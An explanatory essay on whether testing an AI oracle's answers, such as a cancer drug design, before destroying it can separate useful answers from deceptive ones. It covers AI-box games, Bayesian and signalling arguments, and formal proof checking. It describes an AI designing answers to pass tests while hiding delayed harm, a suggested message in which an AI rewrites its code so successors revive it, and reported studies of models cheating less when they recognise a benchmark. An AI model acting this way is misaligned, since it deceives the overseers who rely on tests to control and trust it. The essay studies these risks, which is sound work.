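# Why testing an AI's answers before destroying it cannot reliably separate useful answers from deceptive ones

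## The operator, the confined AI and the argument

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. A person types a question and the system returns text, with no robot arms or network connection. Researchers have studied oracles as a way to use a very capable AI whose aims they cannot vouch for. The operator must still decide which answers to act on.

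Suppose an operator wants a drug for a cancer that no existing treatment cures. The operator is the person who questions the oracle, judges its answers and can destroy it. This oracle is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including persuasion. The operator does not know its goals, so they plan cautiously. They will ask it to design a drug, read the design, show it to chemists, make a batch, and test the drug on cell cultures, then mice, then patients. If the drug passes, they will keep the design. Either way, they will destroy the oracle afterwards.

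Under the test-first rule, the operator asks the AI for a drug design, reads and tests the answer, and then destroys the system. Under the destroy-first rule, the operator stores the answer unread, destroys the system, and only then opens the file. Both rules leave the operator with a drug design and no AI, but the order can affect the AI's incentives. According to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), an oracle that shuts down before anyone sees its answer has nothing to gain by manipulating the reader.

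### Why destroy a system that gives good answers

The operator switches the AI on to get a cure for a disease, but plans to destroy it afterwards rather than keep it for the next disease, because they don't trust it. An operator could easily make an AI harmless by cutting it off completely, but then it couldn't help cure anyone. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an example of this isolation, in which the computers are buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody is allowed near them.

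Building a trustworthy AI instead would mean settling what it should value, and people disagree about that. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that libertarians, communists, Kantians, religious groups and others would each build different values into an AI that acts on its own. All of them would want the same oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. An oracle is therefore a more modest goal than a benevolent machine. But the operator in the drug case cannot confirm even that the answers are accurate, so they fall back on destroying the system, which limits the time it has to carry out anything it might be planning.

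Destroying the AI does nothing about what it has already sent out. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this by assuming a perfect box, which no signal leaves except the answers. The AI can still affect the world, because people read the answers and act on them. The drug case also assumes perfect confinement, with no hidden radio or careless technician, so better confinement would not fix any flaw it reveals in the operator's plan. The assumption is generous. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI companies now make every effort to connect their systems to the internet, and the idea that they would keep an advanced AI in a box has come to seem quaint.

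### Where the problem comes from

The *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. With Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, Bostrom wrote *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which examines how to use and control such a system. It covers physical security, ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming an AI to do nothing but answer, and the psychological weaknesses of the people who talk to it. It cautiously concludes that oracles are probably safer than unconfined AIs. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion, states more bluntly that a box alone does not make a superintelligence safe.

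In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, published rules for a role-playing game he called the AI-box experiment. One person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper. They talk in a private chat for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. Three of Yudkowsky's first five gatekeepers did so. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, he explained that his opponents were people who proposed to keep an AI locked up until it convinced them that it was friendly.

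The operator with the cancer drug never intends to release the AI, but does intend to accept a blueprint from it. Under the 2002 rules, a gatekeeper can accept a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device, one that a real AI could obviously use to escape, without the AI player winning. Yudkowsky listed only as a possible variant a version with a "Trojan Horse gift", in which a third person would judge whether the gatekeeper had accepted one.

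The rules also contain an early form of the drug example. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has provided one, and both players treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper may not reply that the cure killed all the patients, because the AI player supplies the results of every test. Two people in a chat room cannot run a clinical trial, so they needed a rule like this. A real operator has an advantage, since real patients would supply the results, and the whole plan depends on how large that advantage is.

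In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a harder version of the game that is closer to the operator's situation. The gatekeeper can end the game at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends that they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can send one sentence first. A LessWrong thread on this version, *AI box*, invited readers to suggest what an AI might say to save or free itself. Dozens did, with threats, jokes, pleas, proofs and bribes. One participant played the gatekeeper for much of the thread and answered most of the suggestions with a short explanation and "AI DESTROYED".

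Another participant asked why anyone so suspicious would let the AI speak at all. One answer was that "suspicious" might mean a 20 per cent chance that the AI is hostile, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of a useful sentence from a friendly one. The figures are invented, but to someone with those beliefs, asking first and destroying the AI afterwards would seem sensible. Someone else mentioned in passing a plan close to the operator's, in which people promise boxed AIs their freedom for solving an unsolved mathematical problem, then destroy them and build new ones when the next problem comes up.

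About halfway through, the participant playing gatekeeper remarked that they had so far spared two AIs, and that both had offered something apparently very useful in the first message. This was one person's behaviour in a forum game with nothing at stake, but it shows that a person can announce a policy of immediate destruction and then hesitate because an AI seemed useful.

### Is the answer useful, and does the system mean well?

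The oracle in the drug case could have sent one of the messages suggested in the thread. In it, the AI offers designs for a room-temperature superconductor and a "possible cure for cancer", asks the humans to test both, and says they may delete it if necessary. The commenter explained that before sending the message, the AI alters its own code so that any later version will want to revive and obey earlier ones. If the inventions prove profitable, the humans will reinstall the AI or build a successor from the same code, and the successor will then revive the original and obey it.

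Whether the answer is useful is a separate question from whether the system means well. The operator could receive a drug that works from a system pursuing its own survival, and a system whose only aim is to help could be wrong about the chemistry.

Most of the 2013 thread is about the second question, because the participants imagined deciding whether to release the AI. They doubted they could answer it from the AI's messages. One wrote that mathematics is good proof of intelligence "but says nothing about friendliness". Another argued that an unfriendly AI will say whatever it thinks people expect from a friendly one, and that a friendly AI would probably say the same things, because it would also want to get out and do some good.

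The AI's aims still matter after it is gone, because no trial covers everything that a drug will do, in every patient, over a lifetime. The operator's plan is appealing partly because it seems to make those aims irrelevant, leaving the operator to find out only whether the drug works. But the operator also has to assume that the drug's untested effects will be consistent with the trial results. That assumption is reasonable if nothing chose the molecule with the trial in mind, but it may not be if the AI did.

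This is why deception has to be defined by how the system chose an answer. A useful answer does what the operator wants when used, without causing harm that the operator would reject. A deceptive answer is one the system chose so that it would look useful while serving an end that the operator would reject. Whether an answer is true does not determine which kind it is.

An oracle trying to design a working drug might misjudge how quickly the liver will break it down, so that patients get no benefit. Its claim that the drug would work is then false, but the mistake is honest. The oracle would be deceptive if it knew that its compound would shrink tumours for three years and then stop working, but offered it as a cure because the trial lasts only two years.

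The harder case is an answer in which every statement is true. The drug cures the cancer exactly as the design document describes, but it also causes serious damage that appears only decades later and that the document does not mention. If the oracle did not foresee the damage, this is an honest mistake. If it chose this molecule over a harmless one because of the damage, the answer is deceptive, even though a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives a similar warning about brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills".

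The message about the superconductor and the cure doesn't quite fit these definitions. The drug may be entirely good, and the message does harm only if somebody reinstalls the system out of gratitude or greed. An operator who takes the cure and never reinstalls the system has received a useful answer from an untrustworthy source, which is what the plan was supposed to achieve.

### The argument

Here, a test is any check the operator applies to an answer, whether reading it, running an experiment or using a proof checker. The argument against testing answers before destroying the AI has four premises.

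1. The operator judges the system only by its answers and by tests of those answers.
2. A capable system with other aims can foresee the tests and choose answers that pass them.
3. Passing the available tests does not make an answer right or harmless.
4. The answers can influence the person who judges them.

**Conclusion:** a passed test does not reliably separate useful answers from deceptive ones.

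The first three premises jointly support the conclusion, because the operator has only a pass to go on, a deceptive answer can pass just as a useful one can, and a pass does not by itself rule out the harm. The fourth adds that the operator may skip or misread even a test that could have told the two kinds of answer apart. The conclusion is only that testing is not reliable, since most of the drugs that pass might be good and the operator still could not tell from a pass which ones were not.

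Premise 1 describes the operator's position. A patient who takes a drug from a human chemist relies on the chemist's record, their colleagues, the regulator and the threat of a lawsuit. The operator has none of these. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the operator can't rely on inspecting the machine either. A gatekeeper may announce that they are reading the AI's source code, but the AI player decides what they see, on the assumption that such an advanced system could rewrite its code and control how its thoughts appear.

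Premise 2 is only the conditional claim that if the oracle had other aims, the tests would not expose them. The oracle could foresee the tests without spying, because anything able to design a cancer drug will also know how people test cancer drugs and roughly for how long. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* similarly notes that an oracle able to work out which of its answers will be checked may answer those questions differently. The premise also assumes that some possible answer both passes the tests and serves the oracle's purpose, and that the oracle can find it.

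The third premise would be true even if no AI were involved. A participant in the 2013 thread observed that drugs routinely fail in human patients after doing well in mice, though nobody designed them to fail. If a superintelligence designed the drug, the operator has more to verify. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the task as confirming that an invention does what its description promises and nothing else, and compares it to understanding a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick its examiners. Confirming the "nothing else" is the difficult part, because a trial can measure whether tumours shrink, but nobody can list every other effect to look for.

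Premise 4 is about the operator. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect most oracles to have a motive for manipulating their users through the content of their answers, where manipulation means influencing a person's judgement by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. In the drug case, the oracle could do this through the design document, which the operator reads before deciding which tests to run. The document may contain a persuasive explanation of why one expensive toxicity study is unnecessary. Under the test-first order, the system still exists at that point, so an operator who doubts the explanation can ask the system for another.

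## When a passed test counts as evidence

When a drug design passes its trials, how strongly this suggests that the oracle meant well depends on how often a deceptive oracle would also have passed. Suppose 100 oracles are honest, meaning that they try to give useful answers, and 100 are deceptive. The honest ones sometimes make mistakes, so they pass 95 per cent of tests. The deceptive ones are careless and pass only 20 per cent. After one test each, 95 honest oracles and 20 deceptive ones have passed, so an operator who picks one of these 115 at random has about an 83 per cent chance of getting an honest one, up from 50 per cent before the test.

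Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result without the crowd of imaginary oracles. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds of honesty after the result = odds of honesty before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the system is honest, divided by how probable it is if the system is deceptive. When the deceivers are careless, the ratio for a pass is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. The operator started from even odds, so a pass raises the odds that the system is honest to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent. Honest systems fail 5 per cent of the time and careless deceivers 80 per cent, so a failure divides the odds by 16 and leaves a 6 per cent chance that the system is honest.

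If the deceiver is skilful enough to pass 95 per cent of tests, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of honesty stays at 50 per cent however many tests the operator runs. If the deceiver passes 90 per cent, each pass has a ratio of about 1.056. Ten passes then multiply the odds by about 1.72, which raises the probability of honesty only to 63 per cent.

The 63 per cent figure is correct only if the tests are independent, so that a deceiver that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. A real deceiver might well violate this condition, because it could pass every test once it understood how the operator tests things. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of understanding the whole procedure and otherwise fails at least once. An honest system that fails one test in twenty passes all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. A perfect record would then be more likely from the deceiver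 than from the honest system, and ten passes out of ten would lower the probability of honesty to 40 per cent.

### How sure the operator needs to be

Whether 63 or 83 per cent is enough depends on how much damage a bad answer would do. Let p be the probability that an answer is good, B the benefit of using a good one and H the harm of using a bad one. On average, the operator gains by using the answer only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means the odds that the answer is good must be higher than H ÷ B. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the odds must be better than 1,000 to 1, so the operator must be more than 99.9 per cent confident.

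The table shows how many passes this would take, given even odds at the start, independent tests and honest systems that pass 95 per cent of them. For simplicity, every answer from a deceptive system counts as bad and every passed answer from an honest one counts as good.

| Tests a deceiver passes | Likelihood ratio of one pass | Confidence after one pass | Confidence after ten passes | Passes in a row needed for 1,000 to 1 |
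|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 83% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 99.8% | 11 |
| 90% | 1.056 | 51% | 63% | 128 |
| 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

An honest system that fails one test in twenty has about a 1 in 700 chance of passing 128 tests in a row. If the alternative is a deceiver that passes 90 per cent of tests, each failure halves the odds that the system is honest. Allowing for those failures, an operator with an honest system would need about 400 tests on average to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of honesty. Someone who wants one cancer drug is unlikely to have 400 independent tests to run.

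The ratio of 1,000 is an illustration, and some people would choose a much higher one. A participant in the 2013 thread *AI box* put an effectively infinite negative value on human extinction, but still expected that an AI could offer enough evidence to change their mind. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Test results that a deceiver might also produce cannot make honesty certain, so this person could never accept an answer that might lead to extinction.

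### Would a deceiver give different answers?

The operator's confidence therefore depends mostly on how often a deceiver would pass. Participants in the thread argued about a version of this question. The person playing gatekeeper thought that an AI that tried to hack them, meaning to take over their judgement through text, was at best 50 per cent likely to be friendly. Another participant replied that this misused probabilities. Suppose the AI has a 1 per cent chance of being unfriendly, and friendly and unfriendly AIs are each 70 per cent likely to try hacking the gatekeeper. After an attempt, the chance that the AI is unfriendly is 0.7 × 0.01 ÷ 0.7, which is still 1 per cent.

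A friendly AI gets the same 70 per cent because it too would want to get out. One participant estimated that for each second it spent in the box, 1.8 people it could have saved would die.

The gatekeeper accepted the arithmetic but started from the opposite belief, a 1 per cent chance that the AI was friendly. The hacking attempt didn't change that figure either, so the gatekeeper would still destroy the AI. The gatekeeper also argued that getting no new information was evidence against the AI. That is right only if a friendly AI would have been more likely than a hostile one to send a convincing message. If both were equally likely to send one, its absence is no evidence either way.

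Another participant proposed a game to test whether people could tell a friendly AI from a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Each player privately flips a coin to determine which AI to play, then posts an opening message. Everyone else decides whether to release the AI or destroy it. The coin sets the odds at 1 to 1, as in the calculations above, so people who are reliably right more than half the time must have found a real difference between the messages.

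One entry in the game urged people to study an unnamed subject, X, to improve their theory of friendly AI, and told them not to release the AI because it was too likely to be unfriendly. Someone pointed out that an unfriendly AI could also send this message, even though giving up its own freedom seems like something only a friendly AI would do. The subject it recommended could look helpful but make the next AI unfriendly.

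Another objection was that the game could reveal only the strengths and failings of its players, since real superintelligences of both kinds would send the same messages. Even an openly hostile message would be weak evidence, because neither kind would be expected to send one. I think this is mostly right about the game, since a player who gives themselves away by joking about paperclips is a poor model of a superintelligence. But the objection assumes that a deceptive superintelligence would make no mistakes, and the game could not test that assumption.

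A convincing proof of friendliness is weak evidence if an unfriendly AI can fake one. Several participants had their AI offer such a proof, but the gatekeeper wasn't impressed and wrote that an unfriendly AI would supply a subtly flawed one, so "both a FAI and UFAI can offer me exactly the same thing" (FAI and UFAI mean friendly and unfriendly AI). Someone else, considering a proof that an AI would keep its promises, put the chance that an AI could fool them with a false proof at 99 per cent. If a friendly AI can always produce a convincing proof, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01. The 99 per cent estimate is for a person reading the proof, and a machine that checks each step would be harder to fool.

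### Cheap talk and the threat of destruction

Economists study this general problem using signalling games, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver reads it and acts. The game is in equilibrium when neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy. In a separating equilibrium, different kinds of sender send different messages, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they all send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing from it.

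Economists call communication cheap talk when sending a message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender whose interests partly conflict with the receiver's. In the model, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

Wolitzky (2024) gives a small example in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes. The truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The receiver wants to choose a number equal to the truth, but the sender wants the number to be 3/16 higher, like a drug maker who wants doctors to prescribe slightly more than the right dose. Suppose the truth is 0 and the receiver believes every report. An honest report leaves the sender 3/16 short of the number it wants, while a false report of 1/4 overshoots by only 1/16. The sender therefore lies, so the receiver can't believe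 every report. For some starting beliefs, the sender can still credibly report whether the truth is in the lower or upper half. In general, the closer the two sides' interests, the more they can communicate.

The operator's case is worse, because a deceptive oracle wants its answer accepted whatever the truth is. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk conveys nothing when the sender always wants the receiver to say yes. Suppose honest oracles wrote one kind of design document, deceptive oracles wrote another, and the operator accepted only the honest kind. A deceptive oracle would do better by writing the honest kind too, and the operator could then no longer tell them apart. An honest oracle might sometimes advise against its own design, but a deceptive one could do the same if that made the operator more trusting.

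The threat of destruction strengthens this pressure. The operator will destroy the oracle whatever it answers, so only its answer will outlast it. Whether the oracle aims to cure patients with the drug or to cause harm it has hidden in the design, it fails if the operator throws the design away. Honest and deceptive systems therefore both have reason to submit a design that chemists will like and that will do well in trials. If the operator might delay destroying a system that seems useful, both have a further reason to seem useful.

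In one example from the thread, a participant suggested that an AI facing destruction might use its message to give good advice, and the gatekeeper found this hard to criticise. But another participant pointed out that a hostile AI would do the same, since useful information would make it look like a valuable candidate.

Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender has no stake in the receiver's choice. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who earns the same amount whichever one the buyer chooses. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An operator could likewise ask an oracle which of two drug designs is more promising. But the advice is reliable only if the oracle is indifferent between them. Wolitzky points out that even slight preferences might determine what such a sender says, and the operator doesn't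 know what the oracle prefers.

### What a separating test needs

A test can separate honest systems from deceptive ones only if it requires something that a deceiver cannot do, or would lose more by doing than it would gain from having its answer accepted. The requirement must also be light enough for an honest system to meet. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure at the other, where people can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

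A human chemist who lies risks punishment, but the operator can't threaten the oracle with much, because they already plan to destroy it. The operator can refuse to use a deceptive answer, but only if they recognise it as deceptive.

The operator could instead choose a test that a deceiver can pass only by giving up its aim. If a deceptive oracle wants a drug to cause damage after thirty years, a thirty-year trial that tests for that damage would detect it. The oracle could still pass by designing a drug that doesn't cause this damage, but then the operator would have a useful answer, whatever the oracle wanted. However, patients would have to wait thirty years for the drug, and the operator would have to know what to look for.

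One critic of the coin-flip game allowed for a similar exception. An AI might be able to reveal something that would badly damage its prospects if it were unfriendly. This would only work if people already knew a method that definitely produces friendly AI and could tell it apart from methods that don't. The critic wasn't sure that any such method exists, even in theory.

Another approach is to hide the test. A "honey pot" is a trap that looks like an oversight, such as a forbidden internet cable that nobody seems to be watching. *The Ultimate Testing Grounds*, a forum post on controlling AI, points out that someone has to build the trap and that it works only if the AI fails to recognise it. The post proposes giving the AI false beliefs instead, so that it acts as if it could secretly launch nuclear weapons or rewrite a leader's speech. Testers could then try any situation they could describe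 precisely, but they would need to control what the AI believes, which an operator who sees only its answers cannot do. The post also warns against relying on testing alone. A commenter added that an AI that expects such tests will behave well until it finds an opportunity outside them.

### Deceivers that make mistakes

Current AI models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, found that twelve models could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance, and that newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 warns that flaws in a simulated setting can reveal to a model that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

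*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. These results suggest that today's models don't always behave better when they notice a test. They are less reassuring about the oracle, which would know exactly what a cancer trial measures.

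*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, but it is a case where announcing a test would have made a model look better than it was.

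Even the newer model cheated in some runs after the warning, so it was not a perfect imitator. This is a serious objection to the pessimistic calculations above. One participant in the 2013 thread proposed testing copies of an AI repeatedly, because "a single mistake can out it as unfriendly". Suppose a deceiver makes a revealing mistake in one test out of ten, and an honest system makes a similar mistake in one out of a thousand. If the odds start even, one such mistake would reduce the chance of honesty to 1 per cent. After 67 independent tests without a mistake, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 in favour of honesty, and an honest system would have a good chance of passing all 67.

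Testing can therefore work against a deceiver that is clumsy enough. But if the deceiver slips only once in a thousand tests, the operator needs about 6,900 clean results, even if honest systems never slip. Someone in the thread replied that the AI would probably predict that copies would be used and vary its behaviour accordingly. Nobody knows how often a superintelligence would slip, and the record of weaker models is a poor guide because they are worse at deception.

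Tests are also worth running because honest systems make mistakes. Suppose an honest oracle designs a working drug 60 per cent of the time, and that trials pass 95 per cent of working drugs and 10 per cent of faulty ones. After a pass, the chance that the drug works rises from 60 to 93 per cent. The same trial might do nothing to expose a deceptive oracle that had designed its drug to pass, but skipping the trial would not help with that and would let more honest mistakes through.

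A deceptive system might behave well throughout because it is never sure whether it is being tested. The operator would then get good behaviour but learn nothing about the system's aims. Developers can encourage this uncertainty by making tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes tests that start from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed.

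How well this works depends on what the system stands to lose. If it would gain 99 times as much from successful misbehaviour as it would lose by being caught, it would misbehave unless it thought the chance of a test was above 99 per cent. A system that expects to be destroyed either way has little to lose by being caught. Uncertainty about tests also deters only misbehaviour that a test would detect, such as using the forbidden cable. An oracle whose drug does its damage after the trial ends can submit the same design whether or not it is being tested.

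## What can be checked without understanding the system

A drug trial is an incomplete check, so a drug can still do harm after the trial ends. An operator can check some of an oracle's answers completely. Suppose the operator asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them by hand takes some trial and error, but once the oracle returns 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer in a minute, without knowing anything about the oracle's aims or methods. Multiplying proves that the factorisation is correct, but a correct factorisation can still do harm, for instance if the number protects a bank's messages.

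Premise 3 begins with the claim that an answer can pass the available tests and still be wrong. This is false for factorisations. The table orders four kinds of answer by how much of each a test can check.

| Kind of answer | How the operator checks it | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation, formal proof | Multiply the factors, or run a proof checker | The question may not be the one the operator meant to ask |
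| Forecast | Wait for the event | The result may come too late to help with the decision |
| Drug, software | Try it on some patients or some inputs | Anything that the sample did not include |
| Strategy, research advice | Mostly by judging whether it makes sense | Almost anything |

Anyone can fully check a forecast by waiting for the outcome. If the oracle predicts that a river will flood a town in March, everyone will know by April whether it was right, but the town must decide in February whether to move people out. Probabilities take longer to check, since no single outcome refutes a forecast of 70 per cent. To tell whether events the oracle calls 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time, rather than 60, the operator would need the outcomes of well over a hundred of them.

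### Checking a proof that nobody understands

A proof can have millions of steps, far too many for a person to check. A computer can check them all if the proof is in a formal language.

Checking a formal proof is like checking the record of a chess game. Given the rules, the starting position and the list of moves, a person can confirm that White won by checking that every move is legal and that the last one gives checkmate. They don't need to understand why White gave up a rook on move 20, so a weak player can check the record as reliably as a grandmaster. In a formal proof, the starting position is a short list of axioms, the moves are steps that follow fixed rules of logic, and the final position is the theorem.

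Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, checks them. The author of a proof may use any method, including guesswork, because the kernel examines only the finished steps. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The design suits an operator who doesn't trust the author.

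In November 2026, mathematicians used this method on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no explanatory paper. Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

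The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

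Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis did not require anyone to follow its argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged each run in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reports that one independent checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three, both on large computers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), from the University of Waterloo, reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version rewritten with Claude in about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

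Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool that uses the same family of AI as the proof's author. An operator who distrusted the author would want to avoid such help, and could, because Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands for checking it. Running them requires a computer with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory.

The Riemann case is therefore an exception to premise 3. People have excellent grounds for believing an answer they do not understand, and those grounds would be just as good if a hostile system had produced it, provided the checkers were sound and the statement was the one people meant to check.

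### What the proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to confirm that the conclusion means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in a few lines of Lean that look right and compile, but the statement in the code is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

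If a mistake in stating a theorem makes it false, nobody can prove it. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous, because a proof of the easy theorem would pass every check.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. It holds that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2, and its formal statement takes only a few lines. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on this statement sixteen months before the proof appeared, so whatever found the proof could not have altered the statement.

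Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. According to Buzzard's Xena post, the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and an AI wrote the library that contains them. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully. The same post reports that OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and that for about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

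If an oracle writes both the statement and the proof, the operator must be as suspicious of the statement as of anything else the oracle produces. It is safer for people to write the statement first and ask the oracle only for a proof.

The checker itself can also be wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws, but saw no sign that one had. By then, none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction, while several without certificates had. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to.

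Lean's developers have responded to the bugs by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own soundness. The proof assumes only that standard set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still corrupt con-leche, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to contain the same bug. Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under heavy supervision from Breitner. Lean's original kernel checks the proof, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Claude.

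Even running a check can be risky. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier AI-written proof, he compiled it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because code from an AI could in theory delete files. The Riemann checkers worked on an exported file of proof steps that could not run as a program. An operator who compiled an oracle's code on an ordinary computer would let a superintelligence run software outside its box.

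### A valid proof without an explanation

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that it is true, but few people can yet explain why. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with several AI systems, reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but does not prove it.

Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had complained about AI results of this kind. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems but describes solving them as only a proxy for the real goal, "conceptual understanding and insight". Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had understood something new. The medallists fear that mass-produced solutions without understanding could harm mathematics.

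The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede similarly argue, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that people value proofs partly because anyone can, in principle, go through one and see that the theorem is true without trusting anyone. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. In a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that standards of proof have changed before, and that no single mathematician can fully absorb the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups either.

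This dispute matters only if the operator wants to learn from the proof as well as find out whether the hypothesis is true. Learning from the proof requires an explanation in words, which Lean cannot check. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof it accompanied. The successful Lean check therefore did not show that the written argument was correct. An oracle could likewise attach a misleading explanation to a valid proof.

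### What a drug trial can miss

Nobody knows how to state in Lean that a drug is safe for people. A proof could show that the drug is harmless in a mathematical model of the body, but somebody would have to test the model against real patients. The operator with the cancer drug therefore has to rely on trials.

Suppose 3,000 patients take the new drug for two years. If the drug causes a certain harm in a fraction r of patients, the chance that at least one of n patients suffers it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000, a group of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of at least one case. Under a shortcut based on this calculation, called the rule of three, if none of n patients suffers a harm, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

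The table applies this to several possible harms. For the rare ones, it gives the chance that the trial contains at least one case, assuming the doctors would recognise the drug as the cause.

| Harm | Chance that the trial detects it | Extra cases if a million patients take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Rare liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| Rare liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000 | 26% | 100 |
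| Rare liver failure in 1 patient in 100,000 | 3% | 10 |
| Heart attacks within two years rise from 1% to 1.3% of patients | about 20% | 3,000 |
| Nerve damage in every patient, starting in the third year | 0% | 1,000,000 |

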